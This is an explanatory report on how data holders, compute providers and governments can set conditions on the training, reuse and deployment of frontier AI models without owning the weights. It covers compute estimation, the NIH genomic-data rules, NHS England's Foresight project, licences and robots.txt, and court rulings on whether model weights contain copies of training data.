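# How states and institutions can control the training, reuse and deployment of frontier AI models without owning the weights

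## How a frontier model is made, and who controls what goes into it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best at the time, such as the newest members of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Its developer produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Arguments about control therefore tend to start with who owns the weights, but control can also come from supplying what is needed to make them. Training a model takes data, computing power, money and sometimes legal permission, and few developers supply all of these themselves. Anyone who controls one of these inputs has a lever, meaning that they can set conditions on how the developer trains the model, who may reuse it and where it is deployed. What a lever can achieve depends a good deal on the stage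 of the work at which it applies.

### From data to weights

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a developer begins by collecting trillions of them. Meta's Llama team described this stage in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Much of the text came from the web. The team extracted it from the page code, dropped sites with a lot of personal information or adult content, deleted duplicates, and used small classifier models to select the better material from what remained. About half the tokens in the final mix were general knowledge, a quarter were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were computer code, and 8% were text in languages other than English.

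A data holder controls access to a body of data, whether or not it owns that data. Examples include newspaper archives, code-hosting sites and health services. The training mix is so broad that few holders of ordinary web text could stop a project by refusing access. Developers can also generate text themselves. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published the whole development history of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data.

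Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power, or compute. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then trained it the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including much longer documents and records of AI agents at work.

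This second stretch, mid-training, is now standard for frontier models, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which also measured its effect. The researchers trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 billion tokens, mostly real software-engineering material such as code repositories, proposed changes and build logs. With identical training afterwards, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 60.7 to 64.5. The holder of a large code archive probably has more bargaining power at this stage than a general news site has during pre-training. Meta's results suggest a limit, though. Adding small amounts of high-quality mathematics and code near the end of pre-training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter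 model. Large models may already have learned such skills from the general mix. Meta did not test material that the web lacks, such as patient records, whose holders could have much more bargaining power.

Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions and carries out tasks. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team then merged the five into one set of weights and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in total. The final file is 758 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary disk drive, so copying a model costs very little compared with making it.

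### Estimating the compute

Analysts count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. For each token, a model's forward pass (making the prediction) costs about two operations per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers in the model. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

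C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is close to this case. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked the short formula against a fuller calculation for that model. The fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be wider for training on very long texts, where the model uses more of its compute to relate distant tokens to one another.

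Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only part of the network processes each token, so P should count only the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with about 24 billion active parameters out of 379 billion, the formula gives roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Counting every parameter would overstate the figure sixteenfold.

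A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would finish the worked case in about 64 days.

The two methods use information held by different parties. A developer can apply the first before training starts, but it requires design details and dataset sizes that companies prefer to keep secret. A compute provider, meaning a company or public body that runs the data centres, already knows roughly how many chips a customer has and for how long, so it can use the second to check a declared figure without seeing the model or the data.

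The training compute figure also depends on which computation is counted. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, note that "training compute" usually means the final pre-training run alone. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, counts more, because EU law uses the figure to decide which models carry extra duties. It includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data, even discarded samples, and accepts an error of up to 30%. It excludes the compute used to train a parent model whose answers are used to train a smaller one, so a small model can have a modest figure even though it relies on a great deal of compute used by someone else.

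The worked case is not large by 2026 standards. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it had identified by July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fourteen times as much as the worked case.

### Release and reuse

Deployment means putting a model to use, inside the developer's company or for customers. Under hosted access, customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay with the host, who can record the requests, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. A developer can instead release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download. Meta released Llama 3 under its own licence, and the K2 team chose Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use.

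Serving a model takes compute too. One request takes very little, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that the total over a popular model's life can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. A compute provider therefore has leverage over a hosted model for as long as the host rents its chips, but none over an open-weight model running on somebody else's machines.

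Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer's own post-training can be more extensive; the last round for the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of its pre-training total. At either figure, companies that could never pay for pre-training can afford fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's precautions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, concludes that fine-tuning removes controls built into the model itself, while controls on the platform around the model can survive.

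Keeping a model's weights on one's own servers only partly protects its capabilities, because a developer can train a new model on its answers without having the weights. This is called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but an outsider with an account can do it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, in which they named six companies and put the amount collected at billions of tokens. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, so the companies still had to build a base model by other means, but the agencies judge that distillation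 significantly reduced the time and cost of development.

### Who can withhold what

The table lists the main points at which someone other than the developer can attach conditions. Investors and other funders can do so at any stage that costs money.

| Stage | What the developer or user needs | Who can withhold it | When a condition would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web text, code, specialised records | Data holders | Before the training run |
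| Pre-training | Thousands of chips in one place for months; the money to pay for them | Compute providers, chip sellers, investors, governments that license exports | Before the run, through contracts and permits; during it, by cutting off access |
| Mid-training | Curated documents and code; more chip time | Data holders, compute providers | Before or during the run |
| Post-training | Demonstrations, practice tasks, answers from other models | Holders of expert data, hosts of other models, compute providers | During the run |
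| Hosted deployment | Chips for serving, customers, permission to operate | Compute providers, large buyers, governments | After the run, for as long as the service operates |
| Open-weight release | Permission to publish, where a law requires it | Governments, or anyone whose contract with the developer forbids release | After the run, but before publication |
| Fine-tuning by others | A copy of the weights or the host's tuning service; modest compute | The host; for published weights, hardly anyone | After the run |
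| Distillation | Large numbers of the model's answers | The host; for published weights, hardly anyone | After the run |

Developers differ in how much they depend on other companies for compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, so a condition in a cloud contract would affect OpenAI but not Google.

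### Three meanings of owning the weights

Owning the weights can mean having legal title to them, possessing a copy, or having the power to decide who uses the model. Title is a claim that a court would uphold, and how far the law recognises one in weights is a separate question. Possession depends on where the file physically is. The power to decide who uses the model can come from title, possession, or something else, such as a government's authority to forbid a release.

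Legal title to a model's weights, possession of a copy and control over its use are often in different hands. A thief, for example, would have a copy but no title. When Anthropic serves Claude from rented data centres, a copy of the weights sits on another company's machines. Anthropic decides who gets an account, but the other company can switch the machines off. Meta kept whatever title it had in Llama 3 and wrote the licence, but everyone who downloaded the file in 2024 has a working copy that Meta cannot take back.

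Most methods of control target the power to decide what is done with a model, so they can work for a state or institution that neither owns the weights nor has a copy. When they fail, it is most often because someone has the weights and enough chips to run the model even if a contract forbids it, at least until somebody finds out.

### Four questions for judging a lever

1. Can the developer get the input elsewhere?
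2. Can a breach be seen?
3. Does the condition bind later holders of the model?
4. What can the controller do about a breach?

A refusal to supply a developer is effective only if the developer cannot easily get around it. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer turned away by one compute provider can ask others. However, most of the remaining capacity is presumably in use, and a large training run needs many thousands of chips working together. One provider acting alone may therefore only delay a run, but all of them acting under a single government's rules could stop it.

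Some inputs are easier to observe than others. A provider can count chips and hours, but Erben and colleagues warn that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. Once a model is in service, the host has request logs. Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial operation. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

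Contracts bind the parties who signed them, and a model's developer, host, fine-tuner and end user may be four different parties. A condition on the weights binds each new holder only if they accept it or a law imposes it on them. Distillation is even harder to control with such conditions, because the new model contains none of the original weights, so a condition attached to those weights does not carry over to it.

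Remedies weaken as training proceeds. Before the run, whoever controls an input can refuse to supply it, and during the run, a compute provider can stop the machines. Afterwards, what the model learned is in the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers of models placed on the EU market before August 2025 need not retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Anthropic could close the accounts it traced, but other companies already had the answers those accounts had collected.

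## Terms that data holders set for training

Holders of sensitive records have long required researchers to apply for access, and some now use the same procedure for people who want to train a model. A team applies by naming its members, the datasets it wants and its purpose, which a review body must approve. The team then works under the holder's security rules, often in a secure data environment, a closed computer system where approved users can work on the data but not take it out. The holder's staff check whatever the team wants to take away, and when the project ends, the team deletes its data or loses access.

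Reviewers of data requests can be exacting. In June 2025 the panel that advises England's health service on such requests declined to support a study of heart-valve patients. One reason, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), was that the work was labelled research in the application but service evaluation in an internal assessment form. The label affects the legal basis for using the records and whether the team needs ethical review.

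Some data holders never show researchers the records. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes one such system, OpenSAFELY, which is used to analyse the records of millions of patients in England. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records. They then submit the code to run inside a secure environment and receive only outputs that contain no identifiable information.

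Checking outputs works well for statistics because a reviewer can read a table of hospital admissions and spot a cell that describes only two patients. Nobody can read a model's millions or billions of weights that way, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. The data holder therefore has to decide whether a trained model counts as a finding, which may be released, or as a form of the data, which may not.

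### The NIH rule on models trained on genomes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, restricts the sharing of generative AI models trained on the genomes of its research volunteers. It keeps the genomes in controlled-access repositories, and anyone who wants them must sign an agreement called a Data Use Certification. The agreement already forbade passing the data, or "Data Derivatives" made from them, to anyone outside the approved request. On 28 March 2025, NIH announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) that generative models trained on the data, including their parameters, are also Data Derivatives.

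NIH did not need a new contract for this because, once parameters fell under an existing term, that term's duties applied to them. Approved users may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. Users may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot, which NIH treats as passing it to a third party. The drafting is inconsistent, since an early passage lists training itself among the acts that may disclose data and so breach the agreement, while the later terms plainly allow it.

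NIH's bar on sharing and keeping models is meant to prevent leaks of training data. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a consultation that ran from 30 May to 16 July 2025, warned that generative tools may memorise their training data and reveal it later. It asked about privacy techniques that might prevent this, and about attacks that test whether a given person's record was in the training set. Leaks of genomes are more dangerous than leaks of most data, because people cannot change their genomes and share much of them with relatives. In the consultation, NIH described the bar as a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers could share and keep models safely.

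The next big revision did not include that guidance. In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy whose proposed requirements set no terms for generative models. The draft proposed common rules for many kinds of human data, from genomes and proteins to images of the face. A repository would have to review requests in advance, confirm who is asking, restrict sharing with countries that the US government considers a security concern, and meet a recognised security standard. User registration alone would not count as controlled access.

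The draft does cover a similar case, the imputation server, an online service that fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel of other people's genomes. Users benefit from the controlled data without receiving it, much as customers use a hosted AI model without receiving the weights. Until now NIH has allowed approved users to use such servers only in limited circumstances, and has not let them build their own. It asked for views on letting them run servers that resist known attacks and meet its security rules, provided that NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the servers. A similar arrangement for generative models would let outsiders query a model without receiving its parameters, though NIH has not proposed one.

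Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026. In November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the proposals as under consideration. The March 2025 terms, which NIH introduced as a stopgap, therefore appear to remain in force.

It is less clear how well NIH could detect a breach. Approved users can hold the data on their own institutions' systems, and NIH would not routinely see any trace of a copied parameter file. The December draft cites a report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. Even so, a university has a strong reason to comply, because its researchers will want NIH data again.

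### Foresight and the limits of an approved purpose

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, relied more on controlling where training took place. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight inside its secure data environment. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data covering more than 10 billion events for about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. Names and other direct identifiers had been removed. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Meta's Llama 2.

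The permission came from a data sharing agreement between NHS England and a research consortium brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), set out the limits. The data could be used only for COVID-19 research, and the same agreement required the model and its predictions to stay in the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data or the model. Results could leave only after NHS staff had checked that no patient could be identified from them.

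In late May and early June 2025, after publicity about the project, doctors' bodies objected. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that general practice records collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. The committee could not tell whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, and asked it to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* carried a sharper statement from the Royal College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, who wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". General practitioners are legally responsible for their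 patients' records, so these objections came from one of the sources of the data.

NHS England paused the Foresight project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the controls and said that an advisory group representing general practitioners had reviewed the agreement. The campaign group medConfidential disputed what that review covered. Its complaint to the Information Commissioner, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), quotes official minutes showing that the advisory group considered the application in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of it in the minutes. medConfidential is a partisan source, but the two accounts can both be true if the advisory group reviewed the umbrella agreement and nobody took Foresight back to it.

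The complaint also disputed that removing names makes records anonymous. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of those births remain in her record, and the combination is almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows the dates can find her entry and read the rest of her medical history. This is one reason to keep a model trained on such records inside the environment, even if the training data contain no names.

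The purpose limit was harder to apply than the rule on location. A model that has learned to predict over 40,000 types of medical event can do more than COVID-19 research, even if its makers are allowed to use it only for that. NHS England's case study listed moving beyond COVID-19 among the team's future aims. The agreement apparently didn't settle whether training a general medical model on pandemic data was within the approved purpose if the team evaluated it only on outcomes related to COVID-19. The researchers apparently thought it was, and the doctors were surprised.

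The pause also affected other projects. NHS England had already told the consortium that it could start no new projects under the agreement, and it sent those still in the pipeline to its own data advisory group. According to medConfidential, the group did not support most of them at first. The regulator's full findings do not seem to be public, but medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports a finding that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data. It also reports that the regulator accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a COVID-19 project. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

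Evidence from 2026 indicates that Foresight has not resumed. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) states that the team has not submitted the project for approval since the pause. In an August 2026 preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers confirm that they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had produced predictions. They had not yet asked to export any results. According to medConfidential, a government direction in 2026 authorised wider reuse of the pandemic records. A purpose limit can therefore lapse because the state that set it changes its policy.

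Because the model stayed in the environment and no copies were circulating outside, NHS England could simply suspend access, whereas NIH has to trust each team to delete its files. But the controls did not reveal the dispute. The doctors' committee learned of the work and objected only after it had been going on for about two years and training on the full dataset was complete.

If data holders never let a model out, hospitals elsewhere cannot use it. medConfidential says researchers should instead test the model inside and publish what they learn from it, for example that a drug helps certain patients more than others. Other doctors can then check and challenge the finding. This approach suits medical research quite well, but it would not suit a company whose product is the model.

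### What a European health data permit lets out

The European Union has written a similar procedure into law. Its European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, requires each member state to set up a health data access body that decides on applications to reuse health records. As adopted, most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029. The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, and both companies and universities can apply. The regulation forbids using the records to set insurance terms or target advertising.

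A successful applicant receives a permit that names the purpose, the data and the people allowed to use them. Those people work with the data in a secure processing environment. The access body reviews anything a user asks to download and may release only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, and the environment's operator must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry. Users must publish their results, in anonymous form, within 18 months of finishing. Taking personal data out of the environment can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

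Whether a user can take out a trained model depends on whether the weights count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. An EU permit could therefore let a user take a model out after testing, whereas NIH's present terms would keep it among approved users. Much will depend on how strict the access bodies are and whether anyone can convincingly test a large model for leakage.

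### Commercial licences and web terms

Publishers and websites usually have less sensitive material and want to be paid for it. Their contracts limit time, use and output. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal to license some of their books for AI training. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, reported that the licence ran for three years and that the model could reproduce no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. A publisher can test such an output limit after release by prompting the model. A time limit is much weaker if it only stops the developer from using the books in new training, since the existing model keeps what it learned.

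Some terms single out large models. Since June 2025, the developer agreement of the social network X has barred users of its data service from using posts "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". X belongs to the same group as the AI developer xAI, so the clause keeps current posts from xAI's competitors. The terms of service of *The New York Times* forbid readers to use its articles to train any AI system without written permission. Readers who never signed anything may dispute whether such terms bind them, which is much less of a problem with a negotiated licence.

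Few public clauses bind whoever receives a model next. PhysioNet, a repository of hospital data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has one. It tells researchers to treat models derived from its restricted records as sensitive and to share them only through PhysioNet, under the agreement that governs the original data. Each new recipient then signs the same terms. NIH gets a similar result by limiting collaborators to approved users. Both systems work because there are few recipients and each must go through the data holder.

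Site owners on the open web usually set their terms in robots.txt, a machine-readable text file that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. A site can disallow GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow the crawlers that put it in search results. In September 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, added more specific signals. A site owner can now write `search=yes, ai-train=no` to allow search indexing but refuse training.

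A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it or use another name. EU copyright law gives these files some force because it lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means. Websites can also block crawlers outright, and in July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. Neither robots.txt nor blocking affects copies of a page that others collected earlier or posted on another site.

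### How much text has been withdrawn, and whether it matters

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) measured how quickly websites were closing to AI crawlers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used training collections. In about a year, sites accounting for more than 5% of the text in one collection, C4, had blocked AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the share was more than 28%. Terms of service were more restrictive than robots.txt, limiting crawling for about 45% of the collection. The gap suggests that many owners object to crawling in their legal terms but haven't put the restriction in robots.txt.

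In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web data, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those sites barely affected general knowledge, but losing the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. These models are tiny by frontier standards, so the result cannot settle what a much larger developer would lose. The pattern is plausible, though, because an ordinary fact appears on thousands of pages, some of which will still be open, while the details of a clinical trial may appear in only one journal.

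Larger projects also show that a developer can follow the terms set by holders of web text and still produce a useful general model. The training data for Apertus, a Swiss public model released in 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, excluded text whose holders had opted out, including text from older crawls. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Common Pile, a collection made only of public-domain and openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Neither model was close to the frontier when it appeared.

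### Who can walk away

A typical website has little bargaining power over training. Companies that hold large amounts of fresh conversation have more. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 stock-market filing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Developers pay for a steady supply of data that they can use without being sued, and the seller can stop delivery if they break the terms. Reddit's leverage is still limited, because no developer depends on its data alone to build the next model.

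Holders of rare health, scientific or government data are in a stronger position. There is only one set of linked records for the population of England, and synthetic records cannot supply a medical pattern that nobody has observed. If the state also provides the computers, as in the US government's Genesis Mission, it can attach conditions to both the data and the computers. The value of a rare dataset to a developer still depends on the model being built. A company making a medical model may accept strict terms to get patient records, while one making a general assistant could leave them out and lose little revenue.

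Neither NIH's rule nor Foresight concerns a frontier model. Foresight is a specialist predictor of medical events, and the NIH terms mostly govern academic work on genomes. A contract for any kind of data could easily treat the resulting weights as derived data, forbid their transfer and require their deletion. But a frontier developer would have more to lose under such terms than a research team, which can give up a model at closeout and still have its published findings. A developer that mixed NIH genomes into a general training run would have to keep the whole model from its customers and delete it at the end of the project, so it would presumably leave the genomes out.

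Data holders can more realistically set strict terms for a separate copy of a model. A developer could fine-tune a copy on patient records inside the holder's environment and leave it there, and the holder's terms would not apply to the original. This is straightforward with an open-weight model because the holder can download it. The developer of a closed model would have to put its weights, its most valuable file, on machines someone else controls, and would want its own protections before agreeing.

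## Whether terms on data bind the finished model

Suppose a hospital group licenses a million clinical letters to developer A. The contract allows A to train a model for research only, forbids A from passing the model on, and requires A to delete it after three years. A trains the model and sells a copy to company B, which builds a commercial product on it. The group has a good claim against A. But A may have spent the money or closed down, and B has the model, so the group would like a claim against B too.

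### Why the contract stops at A

Under the rule that English and American lawyers call privity, a contract binds only its parties. B never agreed to the hospital's terms, so B cannot breach them. NIH's requirement to delete a model likewise binds only those who agreed to it.

The hospital's options depend on how B acquired the model. If B bought all of A's shares, A is now B's subsidiary but is still bound, and the hospital can enforce the terms against it. If B bought only the model, it takes on A's duties only if it agrees to. Careful data holders therefore add a flow-down clause, which requires A to make every recipient sign the same terms. If A ignores the clause, though, the hospital is left with a claim against A.

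The hospital could also sue B for inducing a breach of contract, if B knew about the terms and persuaded A to break them. A buyer who didn't know about the terms would not be liable on this ground. A hospital that hears of a planned sale should therefore write to the buyer about the terms before the sale goes through.

Courts have long resisted enforcing conditions on goods against later owners. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement. The US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it. Lexmark might still enforce the promise against the customer who made it, but it could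 not use patent law against a later owner. The Court gave the example of a garage that repairs and resells used cars, whose business would suffer if every company that made a part could keep its patent rights after the sale.

The rule in *Lexmark* applies to patented goods that their owner has sold, but the hospital only licensed its data. The Court's worry about trade still applies, perhaps with more force, because the model is A's own product and draws on many sources. If a thousand data suppliers could each attach lasting terms to the model, B would have to trace them all. Some promises about land bind later owners, but a buyer of land can usually search a public register, and models have no comparable register. Developers who publish weights try to avoid the problem with a licence that each user is supposed to accept.

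### Trade secrets and what B knew

The letters may qualify as trade secrets if they are valuable because they are secret and the hospital has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to anyone who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who owed a duty to protect it or limit its use. B's knowledge therefore matters again, but B need not have persuaded A to do anything. Even a written warning that arrives after the sale can make B's later use unlawful.

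The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive also covers "infringing goods", meaning goods whose design, functioning or production benefits significantly from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. Under that wording, the goods need not contain the secret, so a model might qualify because the letters made it better. It is unclear whether courts would treat a file of weights as goods. The hospital would also have to show that A used the letters unlawfully. If the contract allowed the training and only the sale breached it, B could argue that it received a lawfully made product from which nobody can recover the letters.

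### Whether weights contain copies

Copyright binds everyone, whether or not they have signed anything. It protects the wording of a letter but not the facts in it, so a table of blood pressures would get little or no protection. Anyone who installs a model copies its weights file, so if the weights contain copies of letters from the training data, they are copying the letters too. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, about whether a model contained copies of its training data.

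In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA showed that simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce lyrics by writers the society represents. The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text was itself a reproduction, as Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). The lyrics existed only as numerical values spread through the weights, but this made no difference to the court. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model often gave the next token (a word or part of a word) in the memorised lyrics a probability close to 100%.

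OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but held that it does not cover a copy that stays in the model, because that copy no longer serves any analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* reads the judgment as permitting training as long as the model does not memorise the data.

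The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reports. That left a claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it, holding that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, as quoted by IRIS Merlin. She reasoned that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy, even if someone made copies while producing it.

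MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* points out that the evidence in the two cases differed. GEMA could get its members' lyrics out of the model. Getty argued instead that an "infringing copy" under UK law need not contain an actual copy. A British court might well be more sympathetic to a claimant who showed it whole photographs reproduced by a model.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Getty has permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* places Getty's hearing in November 2026. Even if Getty wins, the developer of a model hosted abroad may still avoid liability, because the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them and stay on foreign servers when customers use the web version (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

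The EU's Court of Justice could have settled the matter for all member states in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. But on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he concludes that training does involve reproducing protected works, but he calls some of his views on such hypothetical questions provisional.

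The Munich court extended its approach on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose AI generates music. It held that storing the finished model on servers in Germany was an infringement separate from the training (Complete Music Update, *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*). According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still counts as a copy. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent reported on it (*Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*).

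The Suno ruling is more useful to the hospital because it would apply to B if B ran the model in Germany, wherever A had trained it. GEMA was also able to sue over the training in the United States, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that only collecting societies can use that route, so a hospital could not.

American law is probably closer to the Munich court's position on this point, though US courts have not settled it. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that a model is legally a copy of any work it has memorised, meaning that someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a narrower view and find a copy only when the work is easy to extract, an outcome they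 dislike as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes, although he had no clients when the article appeared.

On either test the claim covers only what the model memorised, which may be very little. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied enormously between books and between models. In extreme cases a model had memorised a whole book. Famous books often appear in many copies across the web, whereas a clinical letter would probably appear in the training data only once, so the hospital could end up with a sound claim over a few dozen letters out of a million.

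### Personal data after the model changes hands

Data protection law can bind B more directly, because it applies to anyone who decides how to use personal data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a developer built a model by processing personal data unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators should ask whether another company deploying it appropriately checked how it was built. B would need to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. The check should be more thorough if B's use poses greater risks to the patients.

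A regulator that finds a breach can fine the developer or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate. The regulator weighs the risk to individuals and the seriousness of the breach against what is technically and financially feasible, and may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A frontier developer would no doubt cite the cost of its training run as a reason not to erase the model.

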